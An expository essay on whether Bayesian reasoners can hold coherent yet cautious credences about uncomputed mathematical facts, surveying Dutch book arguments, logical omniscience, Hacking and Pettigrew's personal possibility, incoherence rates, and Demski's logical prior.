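# Bayesian coherence under computational uncertainty: can consistent beliefs be cautious about what has not been computed?

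## What coherence requires, and why unfinished computation is a problem for it

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of how strongly a person or machine ought to believe things. It represents each degree of belief, or *credence*, as a number between 0 and 1. Its two central rules are that the credences someone holds at one time must obey the axioms of probability, and that new evidence must change them by a fixed formula. The theory works well for ignorance about the world, such as how a coin landed or whether it will rain, but poorly for ignorance about the answer to a sum that nobody has worked out.

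Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) used this example to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. A person may not know the program's input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she did not see, in which case she has to look. Or she may know exactly what the program does but not have had time to work through it, in which case thinking alone could settle the matter. The second kind is called *logical uncertainty*, or *computational uncertainty* when the claim concerns a program's output. Most people would give D a credence of about one half, but standard Bayesian theory forbids this. Much of the work since has asked whether a reasoner can keep one consistent set of credences and still be cautious about what she has not computed, or whether the consistency requirement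 has to be relaxed.

### Credences as betting prices

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives a compact version of the axioms for sentences. Write P(A) for the credence in sentence A, a number from 0 to 1. Then:

- A trivially true sentence, such as "D or not D", has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

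If A is a trivial truth, the last axiom becomes 1 = P(B) + P(not B), so the credences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1.

The classic argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, is based on treating credences as prices. Someone with credence 0.6 in D should think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if D is true. Suppose she also has credence 0.6 in not-D, and a bookie sells her a ticket on each.

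| | Digit is even | Digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "even", price 60 cents | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Ticket on "odd", price 60 cents | −60 cents | +40 cents |
| Total | −20 cents | −20 cents |

She has paid $1.20 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return exactly $1. If her credences had both been 0.4, the bookie would have bought the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collected the dollar. A set of bets that she considers individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss is a *Dutch book*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that if prices break the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that prices that obey the axioms allow no such set, given suitable limits on the bets. *Coherence* means obeying the axioms and thereby being safe from a certain loss.

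The argument has well-known gaps, since a person can decline to bet and clever bookies are rare. Its more careful defenders therefore treat the lost 20 cents as a symptom of inconsistency in her credences, which commit her to calling each ticket fair when the pair cannot be. The bookie in this example needed to know only her two credences and nothing about pi.

### Conditioning

Coherence governs credences at a single moment. For change over time, Bayesians add a rule called *conditioning*. An agent who learns E and nothing more replaces P(A) with P(A given E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two simple steps. The agent sets the credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1.

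Suppose for now that the reasoner treats the digit like an unseen coin. A friend has written a program to find its parity, and she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a bug flips the answer. She starts with credence 0.45 that the digit is even and the program prints *even*, 0.05 that it is even and the program prints *odd*, 0.45 that it is odd and the program prints *odd*, and 0.05 that it is odd and the program prints *even*. The program prints *even*, which rules out the two possibilities where it prints *odd*. Her credences in the other two, 0.45 and 0.05, sum to 0.5, so she doubles them, and her credence in D, that the digit is even, is now 0.9.

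David Lewis devised a betting argument for this rule as well. Suppose she plans to move only to 0.7 if the program prints *even*. Before it runs, the bookie sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

- $1 if the digit is even and the program prints *even*, for 45 cents;
- 90 cents if the program prints *odd*, for 45 cents;
- 20 cents if the program prints *even*, for 10 cents.

She has spent $1. If the program prints *odd*, she collects 90 cents. If it prints *even*, she collects 20 cents, and the bookie then pays her new price of 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even. That sale cancels her first ticket, so she again ends up with 90 cents.

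This argument is weaker than the one for the axioms. Bas van Fraassen observed that the scheme works only against someone who has committed herself in advance to a deviant plan, not against someone who simply changes her mind. The scheme also needs a list, written beforehand, of mutually exclusive things that she might learn. Such a list is easy to write for a program with two possible printouts, but much harder for a mathematician who does not know which theorem she will prove next.

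### Why every theorem gets probability 1

The coin comparison now has to go, because coherence does not permit it. The proof is short.

1. If A implies B, then P(A) is no greater than P(B). By the third axiom, P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A). Since A implies B, "B and A" is equivalent to A, so the first term is just P(A), and the second term cannot be negative.
2. The reasoner accepts the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and gives them probability 1.
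3. A calculation of the digit is a finite chain of steps, each of which follows from those axioms. So if the digit is in fact even, the axioms imply D.
4. Therefore P(D) is at least 1, which means that it is 1. If the digit is odd, the same steps give P(not D) = 1 and P(D) = 0.

The requirements of coherence apply whether or not the reasoner has done the calculation. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of a true claim about the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. It is usually called *logical omniscience*, which means certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one believes. Doubting the axioms does not help much. The philosopher David Corfield notes in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (2001) that someone who gave standard set theory a credence of only 0.5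 would still have to give at least 0.5 to everything provable from it, however obscure.

The proof can also be understood in terms of a theory's *models*, the mathematical structures in which its axioms hold. By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, coherent credences that give a theory probability 1 amount to a probability distribution over its models. A theorem holds in every model, so the digit has the same parity in all of them. In *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes that proofs cannot change a Bayesian agent's credences, because conditioning on a theorem rules out no models and leaves their probabilities unchanged. Such an agent "has no need to do math". He considers one way out, in which an unproved conjecture has only upper and lower bounds on its probability until it is settled. But every related sentence that does have a probability has 0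 or 1, so the bounds for D would be 0 and 1, which are uninformative.

A reasoner can run a program to settle this one digit, but she can't do the same for all sentences, because no procedure decides in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. Checking for coherence is hard even in the fragment of logic that has only "and", "or" and "not", as a reader's comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory: An Introduction* sketches. Take *n* clauses and offer, on each, a bet that costs 1 and pays *n* + 1. Someone who buys all the bets is certain to profit exactly when at least one clause must be true. Checking that is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Checking one's own credences for coherence is therefore also an unfinished computation.

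She might instead guess, setting her credence in D to 0 or 1. That has some chance of matching the truth, whereas 0.5 is certain to be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds, plausibly, that the intermediate credence can be more rational because it reflects the information she has. Corfield gives a similar example. Surely it is reasonable to prefer a bet that the trillionth digit of pi is between 0 and 8 to a bet at the same odds that it is 9. But if the digit is 9, coherence requires the opposite preference.

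She also cannot write down 0.5 and leave the rest of the theory unchanged. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, shows why. Suppose the digit is even. Then "the digit is odd" contradicts arithmetic, and a contradiction implies every statement, including "I will win a billion dollars". If she gives "the digit is odd" a credence of 0.5, step 1 above requires her to give at least 0.5 to winning the billion. The axioms must therefore be weakened, but only selectively.

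The betting argument suggests where. Someone who priced D at 0.5 would lose for certain to a bookie who knew the digit, but that bookie would have had to compute it. Corfield remarks that losing to someone who knows more does not make a person irrational, whether in mathematics or in horse racing. But the boundary between ignorance and irrationality is not sharp. He imagines someone with credence 0.6 that 91 is prime, who is shown that 7 × 13 = 91. It is fair to criticise her for not checking, since checking would have taken almost no effort. So the objection to an incoherent credence seems to grow stronger as the computation that would expose it gets easier. A similar idea is behind Garrabrant induction, a 2016 method that treats credences as market prices and requires only that no fast betting program can make unlimited profits from them.

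Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, cautions against calling any of this missing information. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves knows every rule and can see every piece, so explaining the mate to him would give him no new fact. A person who knows a series for pi is in the same position regarding D. The answer is implicit in what she knows, but she has not yet put it into a form she can use.

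### What a reasoner may expect of her own later credences

Conditioning has a consequence that matters a great deal for anyone who wants to be cautious about beliefs she expects to revise. Let R be "the program prints *even*". Then

P(D) = P(D and R) + P(D and not R)

P(D) = P(R) × P(D given R) + P(not R) × P(D given not R).

The first line is the third axiom, and the second rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability. P(D given R) is the credence she will have tomorrow if the program prints *even*, and P(D given not R) is the credence she will have otherwise. Today's credence therefore equals the expected value of tomorrow's, which is the average of her possible credences weighted by their probabilities. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

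Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A LessWrong wiki entry with the same title also gives its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. The essay takes its example from Friedrich Spee, a confessor to accused witches. If a woman fled on hearing the charge, the judges took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. If either response would have made them more certain of her guilt, they should have been more certain already. Likewise, for the digit, a coherent reasoner cannot give D a probability of 0.5 today and expect to give it 0.6, on average, once the program has run.

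A reasoner can coherently expect her credence to change, as long as the expected change is zero. Before the program prints anything, she is sure that her credence will move from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. She may even know which direction is more likely. If she gives 0.8 to the claim that the digit is 7 or lower, and knows that a flawless program will report the digit tomorrow, there is a 0.8 chance that her credence rises by 0.2 and a 0.2 chance that it falls by 0.8. Each change multiplied by its probability is 0.16, so the two cancel. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives an example with more outcomes, in which an analyst with a symmetric prior about an unknown success rate considers two future trials. The chances of two, one or no successes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and her estimates of the rate afterwards would be 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3. The weighted average of these estimates is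 1/2, which is her current estimate.

Coherence also constrains how much a credence can be expected to move. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement by the squared change in a credence and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), and prove that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. With the buggy program, the credence moves by 0.4, which squares to 0.16, and uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. Large swings are therefore coherent only if they reduce uncertainty on average.

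All this assumes that the later credence comes from learning. Van Fraassen's principle of *Reflection* is a similar requirement: on the supposition that her future credence in A will be *r*, a person's present credence in A should be *r*. The principle has clear exceptions. In William Talbott's example, a person ate spaghetti last night and will have forgotten it in a year. Her future credence of 0.1 that she ate it is no reason to doubt it now. In David Christensen's example, a person has swallowed a drug that will convince him he can fly. People should defer to their later beliefs when those beliefs come from more evidence or more thought.

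For D itself, a fully coherent reasoner satisfies the expected-credence rule trivially, because her credence is 1 both today and tomorrow, or 0 on both days. The reasoner at 0.5 satisfies it nontrivially, but only because the derivation uses just D, R and their combinations and never connects D to the axioms of arithmetic. Her credences are coherent over that small set of sentences. It is much harder to say whether they can stay coherent as the set grows and more proofs connect its sentences.

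### Three kinds of pessimism

"Pessimistic" can describe different attitudes to an unfinished computation. Suppose a reasoner will win a prize if the digit is even, and assigns "even" a credence of 0.05. This is *pessimism about content*, a low probability for a good outcome. A coherent reasoner can easily hold this attitude by assigning the other 0.95 to "odd".

*Worst-case pessimism* means judging an option by the least favourable of several probability distributions. If she considers two distributions, one that gives "even" a probability of 0.3 and another that gives it 0.7, she values a $1 ticket on "even" at 30 cents, using the first, and a $1 ticket on "odd" at 30 cents, using the second. If these values are read as credences, they sum to 0.6, which violates P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

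A reasoner can also have a single distribution, with 0.5 on each parity, and still refuse to sign a contract today whose value depends on the digit, because the program will finish tomorrow. This is *distrust of early beliefs*. She holds back from commitments because she expects more computation to improve her judgement. This kind of caution needs closer study because, under the expected-credence rule, she cannot expect her credence to rise or fall on average, but she can expect her later credence to be better informed.

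Decision theory is relevant because an agent that acts on its early beliefs suffers from their errors. Updateless decision theory, which took shape between 2009 and 2018, makes agents act on their early beliefs. If those beliefs include guesses about mathematics, a bad guess about a digit of pi can keep determining what the agent does even after the program has printed the answer.

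## 1967 to 2012: philosophers and statisticians relax the demand

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability, published a paper on the theory's difficulties. In one, a person must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether doing so would lead to paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

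A better theory would have to allow for computations that are worth paying for. Suppose she wins $1 if she correctly names the parity of the 87,653rd digit. Let D be the claim that the digit is even. If her credence in D is one half, she expects to win 50 cents by guessing. If she computes the digit first, she expects to win the full dollar, so she should be willing to pay up to 50 cents for the answer. A coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic already gives D a credence of 0 or 1, and so would pay nothing.

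### Worlds she has not ruled out

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in a paper printed directly after Savage's. A Dutch book loses money in every possible case, and Hacking asked which cases count as possible. The textbook definition counts only logically possible worlds, which excludes any world where the digit has the wrong parity. Hacking counted every world that the person has not yet ruled out, whether by observation, reasoning or some other way, and called these worlds *personally possible*. For someone who has not computed the digit, it is even in some personally possible worlds and odd in others. No set of bets at a price of 0.5 on each parity loses in both cases, so 0.5 is coherent by this standard.

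Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, developed the idea into a fuller theory. He considers a person with credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". She starts with eight worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and the demands on her grow as she rules worlds out.

| What she has worked out so far | Worlds left | What coherence now requires |
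|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Only that each credence lies between 0 and 1 |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A), at least P(B), and at most their sum |
| A and B are also incompatible | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

In the first row she may even be less confident of "A or B" than of A, because she has not yet considered how the sentences are logically related.

Updating works much as before. Suppose she has reached the second row, with credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. Those numbers fix the weights of her four worlds: 2/12 for A and B both true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. She then works out by logic whether A and B are both true. If they are not, she deletes the first world and scales up the rest, which gives credences of 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C. If they are, all three credences go to 1. The only difference is that she had no credence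 in "A and B", so no sentence on her list expressed what she learned. Pettigrew calls the rule *superconditioning* and extends both the betting argument for conditioning and an argument from accuracy to cover it. The expected-credence rule also still holds. For A, 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4, which is her starting credence.

The theory also has an answer to Savage's question about cost. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who will make a decision on Wednesday never expects to choose worse because she received free information on Tuesday and conditioned on it, and that she expects to choose better if the information might change her mind. Thinking is not free, but the theorem gives its value, which is the expected value of deciding after the thinking minus the expected value of deciding without it. In the bet on the digit this is $1 minus 50 cents, or 50 cents. If the computation costs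 less than that, she ought to do it, and others can fairly criticise her if she doesn't. Hacking had already seen this use for the theorem.

On this view, a logic teacher who doubts a simple tautology is irrational, because checking would take him seconds, while a first-year student with the same doubt may be reasonable. A being that could reason instantly and effortlessly would have to be logically omniscient to be rational, although its observations might still take time or resources. Weighing the effort of checking against its value also gives a more precise answer about Corfield's person who thinks 91 is probably prime. She went wrong if the check was worth more to her than the moment it would have taken.

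Hacking and Pettigrew both let an agent keep a single coherent distribution, update it, and still be uncertain about mathematics. She can be pessimistic about an unfinished computation by putting most of her probability on worlds where it turns out badly. She can also distrust her early beliefs, because Good's theorem gives her a reason to think before she commits, as long as the delay does little harm.

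Sinan Dogramaci objects that this standard is too lax. Any proposition might be false for all somebody knows, he argues, so the requirement to be certain of what holds in all one's worlds is empty. Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. There may be no sentence that everybody must be certain of, but each person must still be certain of the sentences whose falsity she has personally ruled out. This seems right, so there is still a distinction between coherent and incoherent credences.

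A more serious objection is that a sentence might hold in all her personally possible worlds without her noticing, so the standard still seems to demand a limited form of omniscience. Pettigrew answers that she cannot have excluded every world where the sentence is false without realising it, but this is doubtful. Suppose she proves on Monday that a number N is prime if a certain conjecture is true, and on Tuesday that N is prime if the conjecture is false. Together the proofs exclude every world where N is composite, but she may not have combined them. Combining two proofs is trivial, but with thousands of small results, each excluding some combination of truth values, working out whether any world where N is composite remains is the same kind of NP-hard problem as checking a set of credences for coherence. The personal standard demands much less computation than the classical one, but it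 still assumes that she has combined everything she has worked out.

### Smaller languages

Other philosophers tried to fix in advance which logical connections a reasoner has to respect. Daniel Garber did this in 1983 while working on a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein found that his new field equations entailed the drift, he and others took this as strong support for the equations. Conditioning on the drift, E, cannot explain this support, because E already had a credence of 1 and conditioning on something certain changes nothing.

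Garber's answer was that Einstein learned a logical fact, "H entails E", where H stands for the field equations. He treated that fact as one more atomic sentence, T, with a credence of its own. He required credences to respect "and", "or" and "not", and added by hand the rule that H and T together bring E with them. Suppose a physicist who is certain of E spreads her credence as follows:

- 0.3 on H and T both true;
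- 0.1 on H true and T false;
- 0.2 on H false and T true;
- 0.4 on both false.

Her credence in H is 0.4. When she proves T, she keeps only the first and third possibilities, and her credence in H rises to 0.3 divided by 0.5, which is 0.6.

This works within its range, and every step is ordinary conditioning. But the one rule that Garber added is the only thing in the theory that makes T behave like real entailment. Someone who has not grasped that rule cannot learn it by conditioning. As Pettigrew points out, she would have to delete exactly the world where H and T are true and E is false, and none of her three sentences picks out that world. Garber's reasoner must also be certain of every truth of propositional logic, including tautologies too long for anyone to check.

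In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed restricting the reasoner's deductions instead. Her credences have to obey the axioms only over a limited set of sentences, and only as far as she can check using a limited set of inferences. Logically equivalent sentences can get different credences if proving their equivalence takes inferences outside that set. The reasoner with the buggy program was in this position, because her credence of 0.5 in D was coherent only over a small set of sentences that left out the arithmetic. But if she adds the lines of the calculation one at a time, the axioms will eventually force her credence in D to 0 or 1, and she could not have worked out which from the smaller set. Bruno de Finetti had made a milder concession in 1974. His rules extend prices only to sums and multiples of quantities already priced, so someone with prices for A and for B need not have one for "A and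 B".

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, make two complaints about this family of replies. First, real ignorance does not follow the boundary of any tidy sub-language, since a person may miss an easy tautology and know a deep theorem. Second, the proposals come without a decision theory, so a reasoner has no guidance on how to use the modified credences. Pettigrew's use of Good's theorem largely answers the second complaint for Hacking's version. The first remains a serious problem for Garber and Gaifman, and Hacking avoids it only by letting each person's history determine the boundary.

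### Good's assistant

Good accepted that probabilities can change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", but neither term supplies a rule for the change. One of his examples was computer chess, where the evaluation of a position changes as the machine searches further, although the location of every piece is known from the start. Good also invented the *Statistician's Stooge*, which is closer to a method. The Stooge is an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only what the statistician has told him to pass on.

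In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, a statistician knows that pi begins 3.14159 but doesn't know the next digit. A second person, the Stooge, draws a circle around a square and picks points at random inside the circle. The chance that a point lands in the square is the ratio of the two areas, 2/π, or about 0.63662. He tells her only whether each point fell in "a region", without saying which one. To her the chance is an unknown frequency, like the bias of a coin, and she may coherently spread her credence evenly from 0 to 1. After 10<sup>16</sup> draws, of which a fraction 0.63661977236 hit the region, she is more than 99.9 percent sure that the frequency lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the frequency equals 2/π, so he can use her result to become nearly certain that the sixth decimal of pi is 2.

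Each party follows the rules of probability, but only because she does not know what she is estimating. If she knew that the region was the inscribed square, the frequency would be a mathematical constant, and coherence would require her to put all her credence on its exact value. The method therefore gives up the principle of *total evidence*, that a reasoner should use everything she knows. It is also hard to apply in general, because someone has to find a random quantity that matches the mathematical one and hides exactly the fact that the reasoner has overlooked. For the primality of a particular number, there is no obvious candidate.

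### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a more radical reply in their 2012 paper *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, and the 2019 talk develops it. They concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent. They then ask how incoherent it is, using a measure they had worked on since 1999, and whether learning can reduce the incoherence.

They start from de Finetti's betting game. One player names a price *p* for a quantity X. The other, the gambler, chooses a stake *a*, and the first player receives *a* × (X − *p*), so she is buying X if *a* is positive and selling it if *a* is negative. De Finetti proved that her prices rule out a certain loss exactly when they are all expected values under a single probability distribution.

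Let X be the sixth decimal of pi. Someone who thinks all ten digits equally likely will name their average, 4.5, as her price. But X is 2 in every possible state, so the only coherent price is 2. At 4.5, a gambler who sets the stake at 1 is certain to win 2.5 from her.

De Finetti's test has two results, pass and fail. A forecaster who rounds her probabilities to ten decimal places may fail, and so may one who rounds to two, though hardly anyone would call them equally irrational. We can't compare them by the size of the sure loss alone, because the gambler can double it by doubling the stakes. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide the sure loss by a measure of how much was at risk, which they call the *escrow*, to get the *rate of incoherence*.

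In the earlier Dutch book, a person with a credence of 0.6 in each parity paid $1.20 for two tickets and was sure to lose 20 cents. If we ignore the fact that mathematics has already settled the parity, the most she could lose on each ticket alone is its price. The escrow is therefore $1.20, and her *rate of loss* is 0.20/1.20, or 1/6. If the tickets paid $100 each, she would lose $20 out of an escrow of $120, at the same rate. With credences of 0.4, she would have sold the two tickets instead and again lost 20 cents. She could lose at most 60 cents on each sale, so the rate would still be 1/6.

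The rate is different when measured against the gambler's exposure. In the first case he could lose at most 40 cents on each ticket he sells, so his *rate of gain* is 0.20/0.80, or 1/4. The choice of escrow can also change which bets he should make. If someone offers prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 on three outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, equal stakes on all three yield a rate of 1/3 by either measure. But the gambler can raise his own rate to 3/7 by betting only on the first two, which bring in $1.30 and cost him at most $1.

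Neither measure suits D, where a single price is wrong in every possible state. If the digit is even and she prices D at 0.99, she sells the ticket for 99 cents, pays out $1 and loses a cent. One cent is the most she could have lost, so her rate of loss is 1, just as it would be at a price of 0.5. For such cases the paper uses a *neutral rate*, which divides the sure loss by the size of the stake. For a constant *c* priced at *p*, this rate is the distance between *c* and *p*.

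| Price of D, when the digit is in fact even | Rate of loss | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caution in betting also lowers the neutral rate. The framework allows a person to set separate prices for buying and selling. If she will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket on D and will sell one only for 70 cents or more, a gambler who knows that the digit is even can win 30 cents from her per dollar staked, compared with 50 cents at a single price of 50 cents. At the extreme, she will pay nothing for a ticket and will sell one only for the full dollar, so nobody can win money from her.

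### What Bayes' rule does for an incoherent reasoner

Two results in the talk concern Bayes' rule. The first covers adding a new price to a set that is already incoherent. Suppose a person prices three horses at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A gambler can buy all three tickets for 80 cents and collect $1. Her escrow is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.2, so her rate of loss is 0.2/2.2, or 1/11. Someone now asks her to price a bet on the third horse that she must refund if the second horse wins. For a coherent person, this price would be the conditional probability. If she uses the conditional probability formula, she gets 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. By the first result, any price from 1/3 to 1/2, including 0.4, leaves her rate of loss unchanged. The Bayesian formula is therefore safe for her, as is any other price in that range, but it does not repair the prices she already has.

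The second result shows that repeated use of Bayes' rule can correct an incoherent starting distribution over an unknown quantity. The starting distribution must give some weight to every candidate value. The *likelihoods*, which are the probabilities of the data under each candidate, must be coherent and must differ from one candidate to the next. The observations must be independent once the true value is fixed. Under these conditions, with probability 1, her distribution concentrates on the true value and her neutral rate falls to zero as she keeps updating.

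This means the statistician no longer needs her Stooge. She can know that the region is the inscribed square and still spread her credence evenly over the possible values of 2/π, though doing so is incoherent. Her first estimate is 0.5, so her neutral rate for this price is about 0.137. If 61 of the first 100 points land in the square, Bayes' rule moves the estimate to 62/102, or 0.608, and the rate falls to about 0.029. The guarantee applies only in the long run. If only three of the first ten points had landed in the square, the estimate would have dropped to 1/3 and the rate would have risen to about 0.30.

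This is a more accurate description than the Stooge of how someone might learn from computing, because nobody has to hide what she knows. Its weakness is that the neutral rate for a constant is just the size of her error. She can calculate from the prices alone that her prices of 0.6 and 0.6 have a rate of loss of 1/6, but she would have to know the digit to find her neutral rate for D.

The neutral rate would also make a poor target. Suppose she gives D a credence of 0.6 and wants to minimize her expected neutral rate. Naming a price of 0.6 gives an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while naming a price of 1 gives 0.4, so she would do better by claiming certainty. This is why Pettigrew's argument from accuracy relies on *strictly proper* measures, under which a person minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting her actual credence. Squared error is one of these. Under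 it, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.4 if she reports 1. The neutral rate is useful for stating what repeated learning achieves, but it cannot explain why an uninformed person should have a credence of one half rather than guess.

### Wyeth's objection

Cole Wyeth, a researcher in algorithmic information theory, liked the approach of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane and was surprised that people did not discuss it more, but he noted a further difficulty, which is that it needs a coherent likelihood. He made the point in 2025, in the comments under his own essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, which argues that updateless decision theory takes consistency too far. The requirement suits Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a constant from random draws, but perhaps not the most powerful ways of learning mathematics. A mathematician can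 use other facts that she knows or suspects to narrow down what she should expect, even while her beliefs are still inconsistent. Wyeth found no algorithm for this in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's work.

After *n* draws, the typical error in the Monte Carlo estimate of 2/π is about 0.48 divided by the square root of *n*, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many draws. The number of draws needed to reach the 87,653rd decimal of pi this way would be more than 175,000 digits long.

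The method is less confined to random draws than the objection suggests, because a fallible computation also has a likelihood. If three programs, written independently and each 90 percent reliable, all print *even*, the odds on D go from 1 to 1 to 729 to 1. Her credence is then about 0.999, and if the digit is in fact even, her neutral rate has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.001. This requires that the programs share no bug and that each finishes the whole calculation. She can therefore use Bayes' rule to decide how far to trust an answer that a program has already computed, but it doesn't help her with a half-finished calculation.

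Wyeth is right about the use of other mathematical facts. Suppose someone has credence 0.3 that a certain 50-digit number is prime, and she can see that its digits add up to 225. She then learns the school rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The rule is true whether or not her number is prime, so taken alone it has the same likelihood either way and should not change her credence. Combined with the sum, it shows that the number is composite. Conditioning would give that conclusion if she already had zero credence that the rule and the sum were both correct and the number was prime, but then she would already have noticed that the three are incompatible. If she had not noticed, neither theorem in the talk determines which credence she should repair. Pettigrew's account has the same gap. It covers how she should update once she has ruled out a world,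 but Pettigrew deliberately leaves open how reasoning rules worlds out.

The objection therefore does not invalidate the measure of incoherence or the convergence result, but it shows that they are not enough for a theory of mathematical learning. Such a theory would also need a procedure that finds connections between sentences and adjusts credences to fit them. Garrabrant induction was the only worked-out candidate Wyeth knew of.

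## 2012 to 2016: the Demski prior and its modification

A procedure for learning mathematics needs a *prior*, meaning the credences a reasoner has before she has proved anything. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Abram Demski proposed a prior that covers every sentence of a formal language. He described a way to build a theory at random and set the credence in each sentence to the chance that it ends up in the theory.

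### Building a theory at random

The procedure is short.

1. Draw a sentence at random, using a grammar that picks one symbol after another, so that short sentences come up more often than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with all the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Go back to step 1, and never stop.

Anyone who wants the theory to include arithmetic can put in the axioms before the first draw.

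Demski proved that the resulting credences are coherent. Every sentence eventually comes up, and a provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, so the procedure always keeps it and its credence is 1. If the theory contains A, and A implies B, then any sentence that ruled out B would also rule out A and be rejected, so the procedure eventually keeps B too. In the limit, each run produces a *complete* theory, which contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A. An average over complete, consistent theories always obeys the axioms of probability.

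A toy version has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A and B are not both true". Any two of them are consistent, but all three together are not. Each draw gives A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.4, and C, which is longer, with probability 0.2. The procedure keeps the first two different sentences it draws and rejects the third from then on. The chance that it gets A and then B is 0.4 × 0.4/0.6, or 8/30, and the other cases work the same way.

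| First two different sentences | Chance | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 8/30 | A and B are both true |
| B, then A | 8/30 | A and B are both true |
| A, then C | 4/30 | Only A is true |
| C, then A | 3/30 | Only A is true |
| B, then C | 4/30 | Only B is true |
| C, then B | 3/30 | Only B is true |

Adding up the rows gives credences of 23/30 in A, 23/30 in B and 14/30 in C. The credence that A and B are both true is 16/30, which sums to 1 with the credence in C, as it should. The credences in A and B are high only because the toy language leaves out "not A" and "not B". In the full language, those sentences are only slightly longer than A and B and compete with them.

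This procedure cannot be run on a computer because step 2 requires checking whether a set of sentences is consistent, which no program can do in general. No program can calculate the credences by another method either. Suppose A is not provable. Then "not A" is consistent, and the grammar gives it some known chance *q* of being the first sentence drawn, so the credence in A is at most 1 − *q*. If A is provable, its credence is 1. A program that calculated the credence to within less than half of *q* could therefore be used to decide whether A is provable, and no program can decide that for every sentence.

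A program can approach the right credences over time. Demski's version builds many theories in succession. After drawing each sentence, it spends a limited time searching for a contradiction, and if it finds one, it drops that sentence. It stops a theory as soon as A or "not A" appears, records which one, and raises the time limit for the next theory. Every contradiction takes only a finite time to find, so theories with undetected contradictions become rare, and the fraction that contain A converges to the credence in A. Early results can be badly wrong. If the contradiction between A, B and C in the toy example takes 1,000 steps to find, a search limited to 999 steps will miss it, and the theory will include all three sentences.

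Unlike the finished prior, these approximations leave room for computational uncertainty. Demski borrows an example from Gaifman, in which Marin Mersenne believed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 was prime. Because it is not prime, this belief and his other beliefs about numbers together implied that 0 = 1. An approximation that has not run long enough to find the refutation weighs the claim by how well it fits the evidence, as it does any other unsettled sentence. A general law whose proof is out of reach can still gain credence as more of its instances turn out true. However, Demski acknowledged as a weakness that this credence need not approach 1, because a theory can contain every instance that anyone could check and also contain the sentence "there is an exception somewhere".

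### Drawing programs

Converging to coherent credences is a weak guarantee. An approximation could assign a credence of 0.02 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, jump to 1 when the calculation finished, and still be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that this defeats the purpose, since the reasoner wanted a sensible credence before doing the calculation. To address this problem, Scott Garrabrant had already proposed in his 2015 essay series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, judging a method on an endless sequence of increasingly hard questions. The method has to answer question *t* at time *t*, so extra computing time never lets it catch up by brute force.

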